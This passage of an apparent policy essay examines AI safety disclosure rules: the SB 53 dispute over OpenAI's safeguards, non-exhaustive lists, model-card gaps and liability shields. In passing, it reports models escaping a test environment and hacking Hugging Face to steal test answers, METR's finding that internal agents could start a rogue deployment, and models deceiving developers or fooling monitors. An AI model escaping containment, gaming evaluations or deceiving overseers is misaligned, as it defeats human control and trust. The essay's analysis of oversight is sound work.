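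The argument was about which safeguards those were. A High rating calls for protection against people who misuse the model, and the system card's introduction describes measures of that kind. The rating also calls for protection against the model itself, in case it deceives its developers or hides its abilities while they use it heavily inside the company. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had released the model without this second kind of protection, and that doing so broke both OpenAI's own commitment and SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

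OpenAI replied that the second kind of safeguard wasn't required, Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified in the system card that the extra safeguards apply only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy in OpenAI's tests, and the company's internal Safety Advisory Group agreed.

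This reply had two weak points. First, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests, while the Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Second, OpenAI issued the clarification with the release, although SB 53 would have let it fix the framework's wording first. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that advocates AI safety laws, said the text didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher adds that on page 29 of the card, OpenAI conceded that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

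No public ruling has settled the matter. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. Stelling and colleagues observe that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. This case hasn't resolved that question.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. In an article on the incident that month, Nolan quotes Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, who said that the models plainly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. Other experts thought the unreleased model had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. OpenAI didn't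 directly say whether the model had reached that level, but said it would publish a technical report after a review.

By then the legal position had changed. In February, Nolan described the safety commitments in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as legally binding under SB 53. In July, she called the framework a voluntary commitment. Between the two articles, OpenAI had published its compliance document and named that as its SB 53 framework. It may have done so because of the EU's deadlines rather than the dispute, but a repeat of the February complaint would now have to be based on different text.

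In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Nolan and Forlini (2026) report the Midas Project's next complaint, which claimed that OpenAI had published no risk tiers under the new framework for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. But the Preparedness Framework has no category specifically for loss of control, so the system cards contained nothing on that subject that matched what the compliance document describes. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied with SB 53.

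This complaint is hard to judge. In the compliance document, OpenAI says it estimates risks using the tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and a company can assign a tier without publishing it. SB 53 separately requires a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments with each new model, and it is unclear whether the Preparedness results meet that requirement for loss of control. The dispute also makes it harder to treat one document as the minimum and the other as the fuller version, because in the same system card OpenAI went well beyond the law on cybersecurity and may have fallen short of it on loss of control.

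Johnston called the February case embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets": a company picks its own plan, can change it when it likes, and only has to follow it and be honest. If he is right about the facts, OpenAI did less than the minimum rather than stopping at it. Gallagher describes two more cases of this sort. In February 2026 Google released an upgraded version of its Deep Think system that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%, but pointed to Gemini 3 Pro's risk evaluations. Google later said it had run additional evaluations, and a week after the release it published a model card for a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

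The other case, at xAI, comes closer to bunching. In August 2025 the company said it wouldn't deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and said the limit didn't apply to coding models. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time. A developer would get a result like that if it worked on honesty only until the model qualified, as with the refrigerators that just earned their Energy Star label, but one model isn't enough to show a pattern.

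### Disclosure that no rule required

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*. They would have had no reason to if they treated standards as the most they needed to do. For one month from 16 February 2026, METR studied the risk that AI agents working inside a developer might act against that developer. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to nonpublic information, such as how they were using those models. Neither SB 53 nor any other American law then required this.

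METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. The published report covers four competitors and addresses several subjects from the fifteen questions on internal deployment, including capabilities, alignment and monitoring.

The companies kept some control over what was published. METR first wrote a private report for each of them, and by METR's account, they could then approve the use of their nonpublic evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it says otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers of most system cards learn less, because the company chooses what to include and nobody describes what is missing.

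Their reasons for agreeing are less clear. The study began five months before the Hugging Face incident, so the incident can't have been the reason. A joint exercise may have been easier to accept because it reduces the risk that one developer exposes itself while its competitors stay quiet. xAI, the fifth leading developer, didn't take part.

The July incident led to another round of voluntary disclosure. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the law didn't require OpenAI to disclose what its models had done, and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents of their own within days. This is the clearest example of rivals following a company that disclosed more than the law required, and it supports Charnock and colleagues' expectation that comparison can increase disclosure. OpenAI's disclosure was perhaps less voluntary than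 it looks, since the victim was another company that could have gone public itself. It is harder to say the same of Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, considers what OpenAI might gain from tougher rules, possibly including protection from competitors. Leading firms in other industries have wanted stricter standards for that reason, as Whirlpool did with refrigerators. The request would also make sense for a company that had just had a serious accident and expected new rules anyway.

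Anthropic and OpenAI then gave outside evaluators more access. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that developers give teams of evaluators "employee-like access" so the teams could check whether safety practices matched commitments. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff this kind of access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

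OpenAI followed Anthropic within weeks, with more evaluators, although that doesn't necessarily mean deeper access. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR does. These arrangements also differ from ordinary disclosure. Six people who can look around inside a company may learn far more than any system card contains, but the public learns only what they publish. A company can also end these arrangements, since no law requires them.

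Some developers also exceed the requirements in smaller ways. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with publishing its models' specifications and its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything), neither of which SB 53 requires. OpenAI still runs and publishes its Preparedness evaluations, although it has a separate document for complying with the law.

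On the third test, the leading developers have kept improving. Their biggest steps beyond the law came in 2026, after the standards were in place, and some concern internal deployment, where the companies have the most to hide. No evidence suggests that they would have done even more without SB 53 or the Code, though it's possible. The July incidents also gave outsiders a strong reason to keep reading disclosures closely, which prevents a minimum from becoming a maximum in the four-developer model.

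The timing makes it unclear what the companies were responding to. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Rubio-Licht (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body before the public alarm of September, following a July essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. OpenAI was also backing the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that would require developers to embed outside evaluators. A developer that expects such a law has a reason to start early and show that its own version works.

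That could help, as it did when DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs persuaded governments that a full phase-out was affordable. It could also make the requirements too weak. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluation needs measurement standards, a way to report failed checks and a duty to fix the problems evaluators find, or it could end up as "a checkbox exercise". The October and November agreements let the companies decide which evaluators get access and what can be redacted. If legislators copy current practice again, as they did with safety frameworks, those terms could become the next minimum.

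## Does it help to call a list non-exhaustive?

A drafter who worries that a minimum will become the maximum can easily add a sentence saying that the list is non-exhaustive, meaning that it doesn't name everything developers should cover. Charnock and colleagues did this with their questions on internal deployment. When experts publish fifteen questions, readers tend to assume that they considered a sixteenth and decided it didn't matter. A developer that stays quiet about the sixteenth can then say that nobody expected an answer. The added sentence is meant to prevent that assumption.

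Calling a list non-exhaustive takes away a developer's excuse for stopping at the listed questions, but it doesn't give the developer a reason to answer more. In the four-developer model, developer A stopped at four questions because it got almost no credit for a fifth. The label changes that only if outsiders start to reward the extra answers.

### How lawyers read a list

Lawyers call this inference *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, Latin for "the mention of one thing excludes the other". If a sign allows bicycles and scooters on a path, the rule suggests that motorcycles aren't allowed. A related rule, *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"), narrows general words that follow specific ones, so a ban on "cars, vans, lorries and other vehicles" probably doesn't cover prams.

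Suppose a law said: "A developer must publish its access controls, monitoring, code review and other safety information about its internal models." Suppose also that a developer ran a stress test in which a model fooled its monitor in 30 of 100 attempts. Would the developer have to publish the result?

The state would argue that a failed safeguard is safety information, and that the legislature wrote "other" because it knew three items weren't enough. The company would answer that access controls, monitoring and code review are all procedures, so "other safety information" means other procedures, such as staff training, not test results. The company has a good case under *ejusdem generis*. If the legislature had left out "and other safety information", the company wouldn't need that argument, because *expressio unius* would exclude the test results.

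Judges treat both rules as clues to what the drafter meant, so clear wording can override them. In *Chevron v. Echazabal* (2002), a man with a liver condition wanted to work at an oil refinery where chemicals might have made the condition worse. American disability law let employers set standards that "may include" a requirement that workers not endanger others. He argued that by mentioning only danger to others, Congress had ruled out standards about danger to oneself. The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because "may include" introduces an example rather than a complete list.

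Contracts and statutes usually use the phrase "including but not limited to", and it mostly works. In *Cooper Distributing v. Amana Refrigeration* (1995), a federal appeals court held that the phrase was enough to rule out *ejusdem generis*. But in *Shelby County State Bank v. Van Diest Supply* (2002), another appeals court read a clause narrowly despite the phrase. A supplier's contract gave it a claim on all of a customer's inventory, "including but not limited to" the farm chemicals it had sold the customer. The court limited the claim to goods that came from the supplier, reasoning that it would be odd to claim everything and then describe only a small part of it in detail. A long and specific list can therefore weaken the general words, even when the contract says the list is not exhaustive.

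California's AB 2013 already uses a non-exhaustive list. It requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data, "including, but not limited to," twelve items such as the sources of the data and whether it contains copyrighted material. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that rules like this often don't require the disclosures needed to meet their goals. For example, a novelist who wants to know whether a particular book is in the data needs a way to query it. "Not limited to" is unlikely to help her, because anything else the developer has to add must still be part of a high-level summary.

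Calling a list non-exhaustive matters only where somebody has a duty to disclose. A company can breach a duty to publish "all safety information", but a note saying that a voluntary list is incomplete creates no duty to breach. Neither does the sentence in SB 53 that only encourages fuller disclosure.

Writing "i.e." instead of "e.g." can also make a list seem complete, even when it is labelled non-exhaustive. Charnock and colleagues follow most of their questions with a bracket, some starting with "e.g." and others with "i.e." One of the four priority questions asks how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones, "i.e., step changes in key domains such as cyber-offence". A literal-minded lawyer could read this as asking only about step changes, and leave out a steady improvement across many domains.

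### The car that won't start

Legal rules govern what a developer can be blamed for leaving out, but they don't affect what its staff or its readers think of. Psychologists have studied this since 1978, when Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment about cars that fail to start.

In one experiment, people saw a fault tree, a branching diagram of the possible reasons a car won't start. The full version had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Some people saw a version with three of the six missing. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch they saw. Anyone who noticed that causes were missing should have counted those failures under "all other problems".

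*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a later account of the experiment, gives the results for college students and for professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience.

| Group | Missing branches | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" if people had moved everything | "Other" in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
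| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Slovic and colleagues summed up the result in the first row as "out of sight, out of mind". Students moved only about a sixth of the missing failures to "other" and spread the rest over the remaining branches. The battery's share, for instance, rose from 26% to 43%.

The instructions already labelled the list as non-exhaustive, explaining that there was a category for other problems because the major categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". The label didn't prevent the error. But every group read it, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people would have done even worse without it.

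The students' answers have a more charitable explanation. Some may have interpreted the categories broadly, counting a faulty starter motor as a battery problem when they saw no branch for starters. Others may have trusted whoever drew the diagram to include the main causes, which is sensible with most diagrams and most lists that regulators publish. A reader told that a list is "probably" incomplete would expect it to omit a few items rather than half the problem.

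With the same branches missing, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing failures to "other", compared with 16% for the students. That is a larger difference than Slovic and colleagues suggest when they describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as ordinary people. The comparison is based on only 29 mechanics, 13 with the full tree and 16 with the shorter one, but it fits later work. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports an experiment in which people who knew more about the subject were less biased, but still failed to adjust completely.

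This is mildly encouraging for AI because specialists write the system cards, but less so for the journalists, purchasing managers and legislators who read them. Mechanics have also seen thousands of cars fail to start, and even AI specialists don't have that sort of experience with models that try to evade their monitors.

A second study by Slovic and colleagues found that people who saw the shorter trees judged starting failures of any kind to be less likely than people who saw the full tree did. If this carries over to AI disclosure, a short list of risks could make a model look safer overall, as well as hiding the risks it leaves out.

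### What doctors do with "including"

A medical experiment used wording closer to that of a disclosure rule. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a patient with a fever and a headache who took steroids for lupus, a disease of the immune system. They asked 148 medical students whether they would order a CAT scan of her head. Every student read that "many diagnoses are possible given this limited information, including" sinusitis. For half of the students, the list also named four other conditions, among them an infection inside the skull and bleeding around the brain.

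Both versions said that the list was incomplete, and the facts about the patient were identical. Yet 20% of the students who saw the short list would have ordered the scan, compared with 32% of those who saw the long one. The students who read only "sinusitis" presumably knew about the other four conditions, but fewer acted as if they had considered them.

The longer list may have given the students information, since they might reasonably think that nobody mentions bleeding around the brain without a reason. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that this may contribute to their results in general, but they doubt that it explains everything. In another of their experiments, 52 expert physicians each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes for a heart attack patient, knowing that colleagues were judging the others. The outcomes covered every possibility, from dying in hospital to living more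 than ten years, so the average estimates should have added up to about 100%. They added up to 164%, because each doctor gave too much weight to the outcome they were asked about.

Qualified doctors also did better than the students in the car experiment at remembering what a list left out. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 59 hospital physicians about a young woman with abdominal pain. Those who saw two possible diagnoses gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. Those who saw five gave 69% to the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above" combined, which covered the same possibilities. The first group therefore gave too little weight to the unlisted diagnoses, but still remembered that there were some.

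Redelmeier and colleagues offer no simple cure, but they advise doctors to break broad categories into specific possibilities before comparing them. For a disclosure standard, this suggests that naming an item is likely to draw more attention to it than a caveat about unnamed items would. A drafter who leaves out an important question and relies on the "non-exhaustive" label to cover it gives too little weight to what is unnamed, as the students did. The list by Charnock and colleagues, for instance, has no direct question about incidents.

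### Fraud checklists

Accounting researchers have tested whether checklists of warning signs, or "red flags", help auditors detect fraud. Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, gave 69 auditors the details of a real fraud from an enforcement case. Those who used a standard risk checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than those who didn't, even though fraud had occurred.

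Asare and Wright also gave some auditors a standard programme of audit tests, while the rest designed their own from scratch. Judged against a benchmark validated by a panel of experts, the tests produced by auditors who started from the standard programme were less effective against the fraud. Those auditors were also no more willing to call in a fraud specialist. This result may be the more relevant one for AI, because a developer's standard set of evaluations is much like a standard audit programme, and the model being tested may behave in a way the evaluations weren't designed to catch.

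An earlier experiment by Karen Pincus, in 1989, had a similar result. *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments* summarises both experiments as finding that auditors with red-flag checklists were less effective at identifying fraud than auditors without them.

It isn't clear that the checklists did this by narrowing anyone's attention. An auditor who ticks "no" beside thirty warning signs and "yes" beside two may feel reassured by the thirty, even if one of the two is alarming. That auditor saw the important fact but gave it too little weight, so a note saying that the list was incomplete wouldn't have helped. *On the Use of Checklists in Auditing* (Boritz and Timoshenko, 2014) offers a related defence of checklists. It notes that some of the criticism is about generic lists that auditors apply alone, combining the signs by their own judgement, and argues that a checklist can work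 well if its design and use suit the task.

A frontier developer's safety staff don't usually work alone, and a developer can write its own list for a particular model. A published standard, though, has to be fairly generic because it applies to every company. The audit experiments are a reason to be wary of relying on lists, but they compared a list with no list, so they don't measure the effect of calling a list non-exhaustive.

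### Open-ended rules for listed companies

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, has tried removing examples. Companies must describe the main risks of investing in them, and the SEC's rule used to give five examples of what these risks "may include, among other things," such as the lack of an operating history or of recent profits. The SEC deleted the examples in March 2019, reasoning that they didn't fit every company, that some companies might feel they had to address each one whether or not it mattered, and that examples could anchor or skew a company's own analysis of its risks.

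The old rule already called its list non-exhaustive, with the words "among other things". The SEC evidently didn't trust those words to stop companies from covering only the listed items. This was a judgement rather than an experimental finding, but the SEC reads thousands of these filings and had seen how companies used the examples.

In August 2020 the SEC took a similar approach to human capital, meaning a company's workforce. It required companies to describe their human capital, including the number of people they employ, and any workforce measures or goals they focus on in running the business, if this information is material to investors. It declined to define human capital or set standard metrics. It gave the development, attraction and retention of staff as examples and stressed that they were non-exclusive, although a year earlier it had deleted another set of examples because they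 might steer companies.

Elizabeth Demers, Victor Xiaoqi Wang and Kean Wu found that companies wrote more about their workforces after the rule took effect, but that the disclosures varied widely in length and in how many numbers they contained. The open rule therefore didn't lead companies to stop at the one figure it named, the number of employees, but the variation made it hard for investors to compare companies. In September 2023 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended requiring specific figures, including staff turnover, the total cost of the workforce, and how many workers were full-time, part-time or temporary.

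The committee was in effect asking for a minimum requirement. If one company reports that it values its people and another reports 14% turnover, a reader can't tell whether the first has something to hide. A required turnover figure would settle that, though it might also become the only thing some companies report. The SEC's human capital rule was also backed by a legal duty to disclose whatever was material, whether or not the SEC had named it. Most AI lists have no such duty behind them.

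### "May include"

Britain's Modern Slavery Act 2015 has a weaker version of an open-ended rule. Companies with a turnover of £36 million or more must publish a statement each year describing the steps they have taken to keep slavery out of their business and supply chains. The Act says that the statement "may include" information on six topics:

- the company's structure, business and supply chains
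- its policies on slavery and trafficking
- its due diligence processes
- where the risks are, and how it assesses and manages them
- how effective it has been, measured against indicators of its choice
- the training it gives its staff

Like a non-exhaustive label, the phrase "may include" means that companies can discuss more than the six topics, but it also makes all six optional. A company can even comply by stating that it has taken no steps.

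An independent review for the British government in 2019 estimated that more than a third of the companies covered by the Act weren't complying with it. The reviewers blamed weak enforcement and confusion about what the law required. They recommended changing "may" to "must" and removing the option for companies to report that they had taken no steps. In 2020 the government agreed in principle to make the topics mandatory. In a 2022 review, the Financial Reporting Council, Lancaster University and the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner found that about one in ten of the listed companies they examined hadn't produced a statement, and that only about a third of the statements were clear and easy to read.

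These companies were free to cover more than the listed topics, but most of the complaints were about companies that said less, or nothing. Telling companies they can go beyond a list has little effect when they don't feel bound by the list itself. Changing "may" to "must" for the six topics would fix that part of the problem, and Parliament could do it while still saying that a good statement might cover a seventh.

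### The Hiroshima code

The G7 countries published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. It lists eleven actions for developers to take, such as testing models for risks before release and reporting publicly on their capabilities and limits. The G7 countries called the list non-exhaustive and the code a "living document", which they expected to revise.

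A code of this sort leaves each company free to decide what to report. The Seoul commitments did much the same, and the results were hard to compare. *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears* (Hersey, 2025) reports what speakers at the Paris AI summit thought of the first responses. Sara Hooker of Cohere said her company's response had focused on privacy, security, data and multilingual issues, while others focused on long-term risks she called "maybe more sci fi". Lisa Soder, a policy researcher, complained that companies filled their documents with phrases like "we may decide".

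The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had just launched a platform to make reporting under the Hiroshima code more uniform. Companies answer a fixed series of questions, and the platform publishes their answers so that readers can compare them. Hooker thought the standard questions were the interesting part. According to Hersey, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic agreed before the launch to file reports by mid-April 2025.

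Twenty organisations had filed by that spring. The OECD reviewed their reports in September 2025 and found that practices for assessing and managing risks varied a good deal, and that few organisations outside the largest technology companies had adopted tools such as watermarks to mark AI-generated content. Marking such content is one of the eleven actions in the code, so many companies weren't yet doing everything on the list, let alone more.

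The reports provide less evidence of whether the label encouraged anyone to do more. A company answering a questionnaire naturally reports on what it is asked. A developer could mention something else, but a reader comparing twenty sets of answers to the same question would have little reason to look for it. Turning the code into a form made the reports easier to compare, but it probably also made the label matter less. A box for further comments at the end of a form is like the "all other problems" branch on the fault tree.

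### Which parts of a model card stay empty

Model cards offer far more data, because developers have written tens of thousands of them. *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed the format and suggested nine sections, including intended use, training data, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. It said the sections weren't "intended to be complete or exhaustive", and that developers could adapt them to the model.

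*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, using keywords to detect which of the usual sections each card contained. Fewer than half of the site's models had a card in October 2022, but the models with cards accounted for about 90% of downloads.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
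|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers described how they had trained the model, but few described its weaknesses. Companies under other voluntary standards had also answered the easier questions first. A keyword search can miss sections with unusual headings, so the true figures may be somewhat higher. However, the search would have to miss many such sections to close a gap this large.

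The gap was also widening. The share of cards with a training section was growing by about 0.2% a week, while the shares with most other sections, including limitations and evaluation, were falling. Those declines could have come from newcomers with short cards rather than from anyone cutting back, since the site was doubling in size about every 22 weeks.

The environmental section was the other one that grew, mostly because two automated model-building tools fill in a model's carbon emissions by default. Of the 639 cards with the section, 542 (nearly 85%) contained text that exactly matched the tools' template. Developers who built their models in other ways almost never added the section themselves.

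Time alone doesn't explain the empty sections. In the same study, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had short cards or none, spending about 40 minutes on each. Downloads of those models rose moderately compared with similar models. Someone can summarise known limitations in 40 minutes, but a developer that hasn't tested its model for bias would need much longer to write an honest section on bias.

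The cards of the most popular models were nearly three times as long as the average card and described limitations more openly. This fits the four-developer model, since more people read these cards and their developers had more to gain. The developers may also simply have been better at documentation, since many of these models came from research groups used to writing papers.

Another study offers some evidence that the label helps. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined a sample of 378 cards by hand and found twelve kinds of section, five of which weren't in the original proposal, so developers didn't treat the proposed list as closed. But about 31% of the intended-use sections and 30% of the training-data sections were blank, and developers rarely wrote about ethical considerations or caveats. The disclaimer in the 2019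 paper arguably allowed developers to skip what they found awkward as well as add what they found useful.

Newer data suggest that the contents have changed more than the priorities. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards across eleven categories. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics, but fewer than 20% gave any detail on interpretability (how far people can understand why the model produces its outputs). The figure for evaluation can't be fairly compared with the 15% that Liang and colleagues found, because the newer study used a far smaller and more varied sample and rated how completely each card covered a topic, whereas Liang and colleagues searched for keywords.

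Most of these cards describe models by academics, hobbyists and small companies rather than frontier developers. Few of their writers face reporters or regulators, so the cards are a good test of what a list with a disclaimer achieves with almost no outside scrutiny. We can infer little from them about what Anthropic or OpenAI would do with such a list.

### What the label needs beside it

On its own, the label mainly protects people who want to disclose more. A safety researcher whose manager says the standard doesn't require stress tests can point to the sentence saying the list is incomplete. A journalist can use it to ask why a system card doesn't disclose more. These benefits are modest, but adding the label takes almost no effort, and none of the evidence suggests that it reduces disclosure. It could do harm indirectly if drafters use it as an excuse to leave out a question they know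 is important.

Calling a list non-exhaustive only helps if people see the label. Charnock and colleagues put theirs in the limitations section and the impact statement. The table of fifteen questions does have a column headed "Example disclosures", but a regulator who copied the four priority questions into a form would leave out the caveat. They would be more likely to include it if it were at the top of the list.

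The choice of examples also matters. If the drafter of the invented clause had written "access controls, stress-test results, recent incidents and other safety information", the company could no longer argue that the clause covered only procedures. Varied examples should also help readers think of more kinds of information, since someone who has just read about incidents is more likely to think of near misses than someone who has just read about code review. The SEC's worry that examples skew a company's analysis applies most strongly when the examples are all of one kind.

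A drafter can also state what the disclosure is for. Shen and colleagues found a gap between the goals of data transparency rules and the disclosures those rules require, and sometimes the rules state no goal. Without a stated goal, nobody can argue that a particular omission matters. A developer told only that a list is non-exhaustive knows that something is missing but not what. It would have a rough idea if the drafter added, "An outside expert should be able to judge whether an internal model could have evaded monitoring in the last three months." A developer that answered all four priority questions might still fall short of that purpose, and a reader could explain why.

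Compliance is harder to check with an open list than with a closed one. Shen and colleagues distinguish between verifying that a developer used the data it disclosed and verifying that it disclosed all the data it used. The second is very difficult without knowing what to test for. The same is true of safety information. A regulator can see at once that a developer skipped a question on the list, but it can't see that the developer left out relevant information the list didn't ask for, unless it has staff who know the subject or access to the company's own records.

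Calling a list non-exhaustive gives the regulator nothing to enforce unless the standard also includes a residual duty, a binding obligation to disclose whatever else matters. When the SEC deleted its examples in 2019, companies still had to disclose their significant risks because that duty remained in the rule. If a regulator deleted the four priority questions on internal deployment and kept only the statement that the list was non-exhaustive, developers would have no duty to disclose anything.

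## When does the law turn a minimum into a maximum?

A residual duty can also come from outside the disclosure standard. American companies owe a general duty of reasonable care to people their products might injure, even if no regulator has listed the danger. A minimum becomes a legal maximum when the law removes that duty. A legislature can make compliance with the standard a complete defence in court, or Congress can use preemption to stop the states, and sometimes their juries, from requiring more.

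### Why following the rules isn't usually a defence

In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when two of the barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had predicted the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver. Only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner could fairly say that it had done what nearly every other company did.

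The owner lost anyway in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common prudence is usually reasonable prudence, but wrote that "strictly it is never its measure", because a whole trade can be slow to adopt a cheap and useful device. Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* records that later courts have quoted him in cases about a trucker's cargo and a train derailment.

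An AI developer takes the same risk if it drops a safeguard because no competitor uses it. If the safeguard was cheap and people were hurt because it was missing, a court following Hand could find the developer negligent even though it had followed the industry consensus.

Courts treat government rules in much the same way. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, says that complying with a regulation doesn't rule out negligence if a reasonable person would have taken further precautions. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* quotes a court that called advisory guidelines relevant but "not conclusive". It also lists cases in which following industry standards didn't protect a company from punitive damages. In one, the manufacturer had resisted safer designs for economic reasons, and in another, the company knew about a remaining danger and didn't warn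 anyone.

Fryc thinks compliance could still decide most AI cases under strict liability, where the victim has to show that a product was defective but not that its maker was careless. The prediction is bold because courts have yet to establish how strict liability applies to AI.

California wrote the usual rule into SB 53, which provides that its duties add to those under other laws and don't relieve anyone of them. A developer could therefore publish every document SB 53 requires and still lose a negligence suit. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 had nearly the same clause.

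### Defences for companies that follow a framework

Some states have begun to offer safe harbours, which protect a company from some kinds of liability if it follows a named standard. Ohio did this in 2018 for companies that suffer data breaches. Texas's AI law now gives a defence to companies that follow the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US government's standards agency, or another recognised framework, such as the international standard ISO 42001.

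The Texas defence is quite narrow. Only the state's Attorney General can sue under the law, and to use the defence a company must both follow the framework and have discovered the violation through its own internal review. The defence doesn't stop an injured person from suing for negligence. Colorado's first AI law was broader. It required some companies to adopt a risk framework and also gave them a defence for doing so. A working group later proposed removing the references to outside standards, according to Fryc, and Colorado has since replaced the law.

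Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would go further and protect developers from product liability suits. To qualify, a developer would have to test and audit its system "consistent with industry best practices" and send the Attorney General a data sheet on the system's intended uses, training data, foreseeable risks and adversarial test results. These bills would define a company's legal duty by common practice, which Hand refused to do.

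A safe harbour can stop a company from taking precautions that would be worth their cost. Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing an accident for which courts would award $20 billion, an expected cost of $20 million a year. A new safeguard costs $5 million a year and halves the chance. Without a safe harbour, the safeguard saves the developer $10 million a year in expected damages, so the developer buys it. With a safe harbour that doesn't require the safeguard, buying it saves nothing in damages, so the developer would need another reason to buy it, such as protecting its reputation.

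Supporters of safe harbours can use the same example. The protection is worth $20 million a year to this developer, far more than SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation, so it might persuade a company that ignores weaker incentives. In the four-developer model, the laggard D answered four questions only after the reward for doing so rose from 40 to 100.

They can also argue that the fear of lawsuits discourages openness. A developer that publishes a bad stress-test result gives a future plaintiff evidence that it knew about the danger, so its lawyers may want it to withhold the result or not run the test. Congress dealt with a similar worry in 1998, when companies were checking their computers for the year-2000 bug. It limited the use of a company's statements about its readiness as evidence against it, but didn't excuse the failures. An AI law could likewise limit the use of a developer's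 disclosures as evidence while leaving the developer liable for its conduct.

### The Illinois liability shield

Illinois considered a much broader liability shield in 2026, SB 3444, which Democratic state senator Bill Cunningham introduced on 4 February. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), the developer of a frontier model would not be liable for "critical harms" if it didn't cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and transparency reports. A merely careless developer would therefore escape liability if it had published these documents.

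The bill defined a critical harm as one that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people, or causes at least $1 billion in property damage. Oddly, victims could have sued a developer for negligence if its carelessness seriously injured 60 people, but not if it injured 600.

A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency, according to BillTrack50, which tracks state bills. The shield would end if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

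OpenAI supported the bill (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes this as a change for a company that had mostly fought restrictive bills, and notes that critics found the measure unusually permissive.

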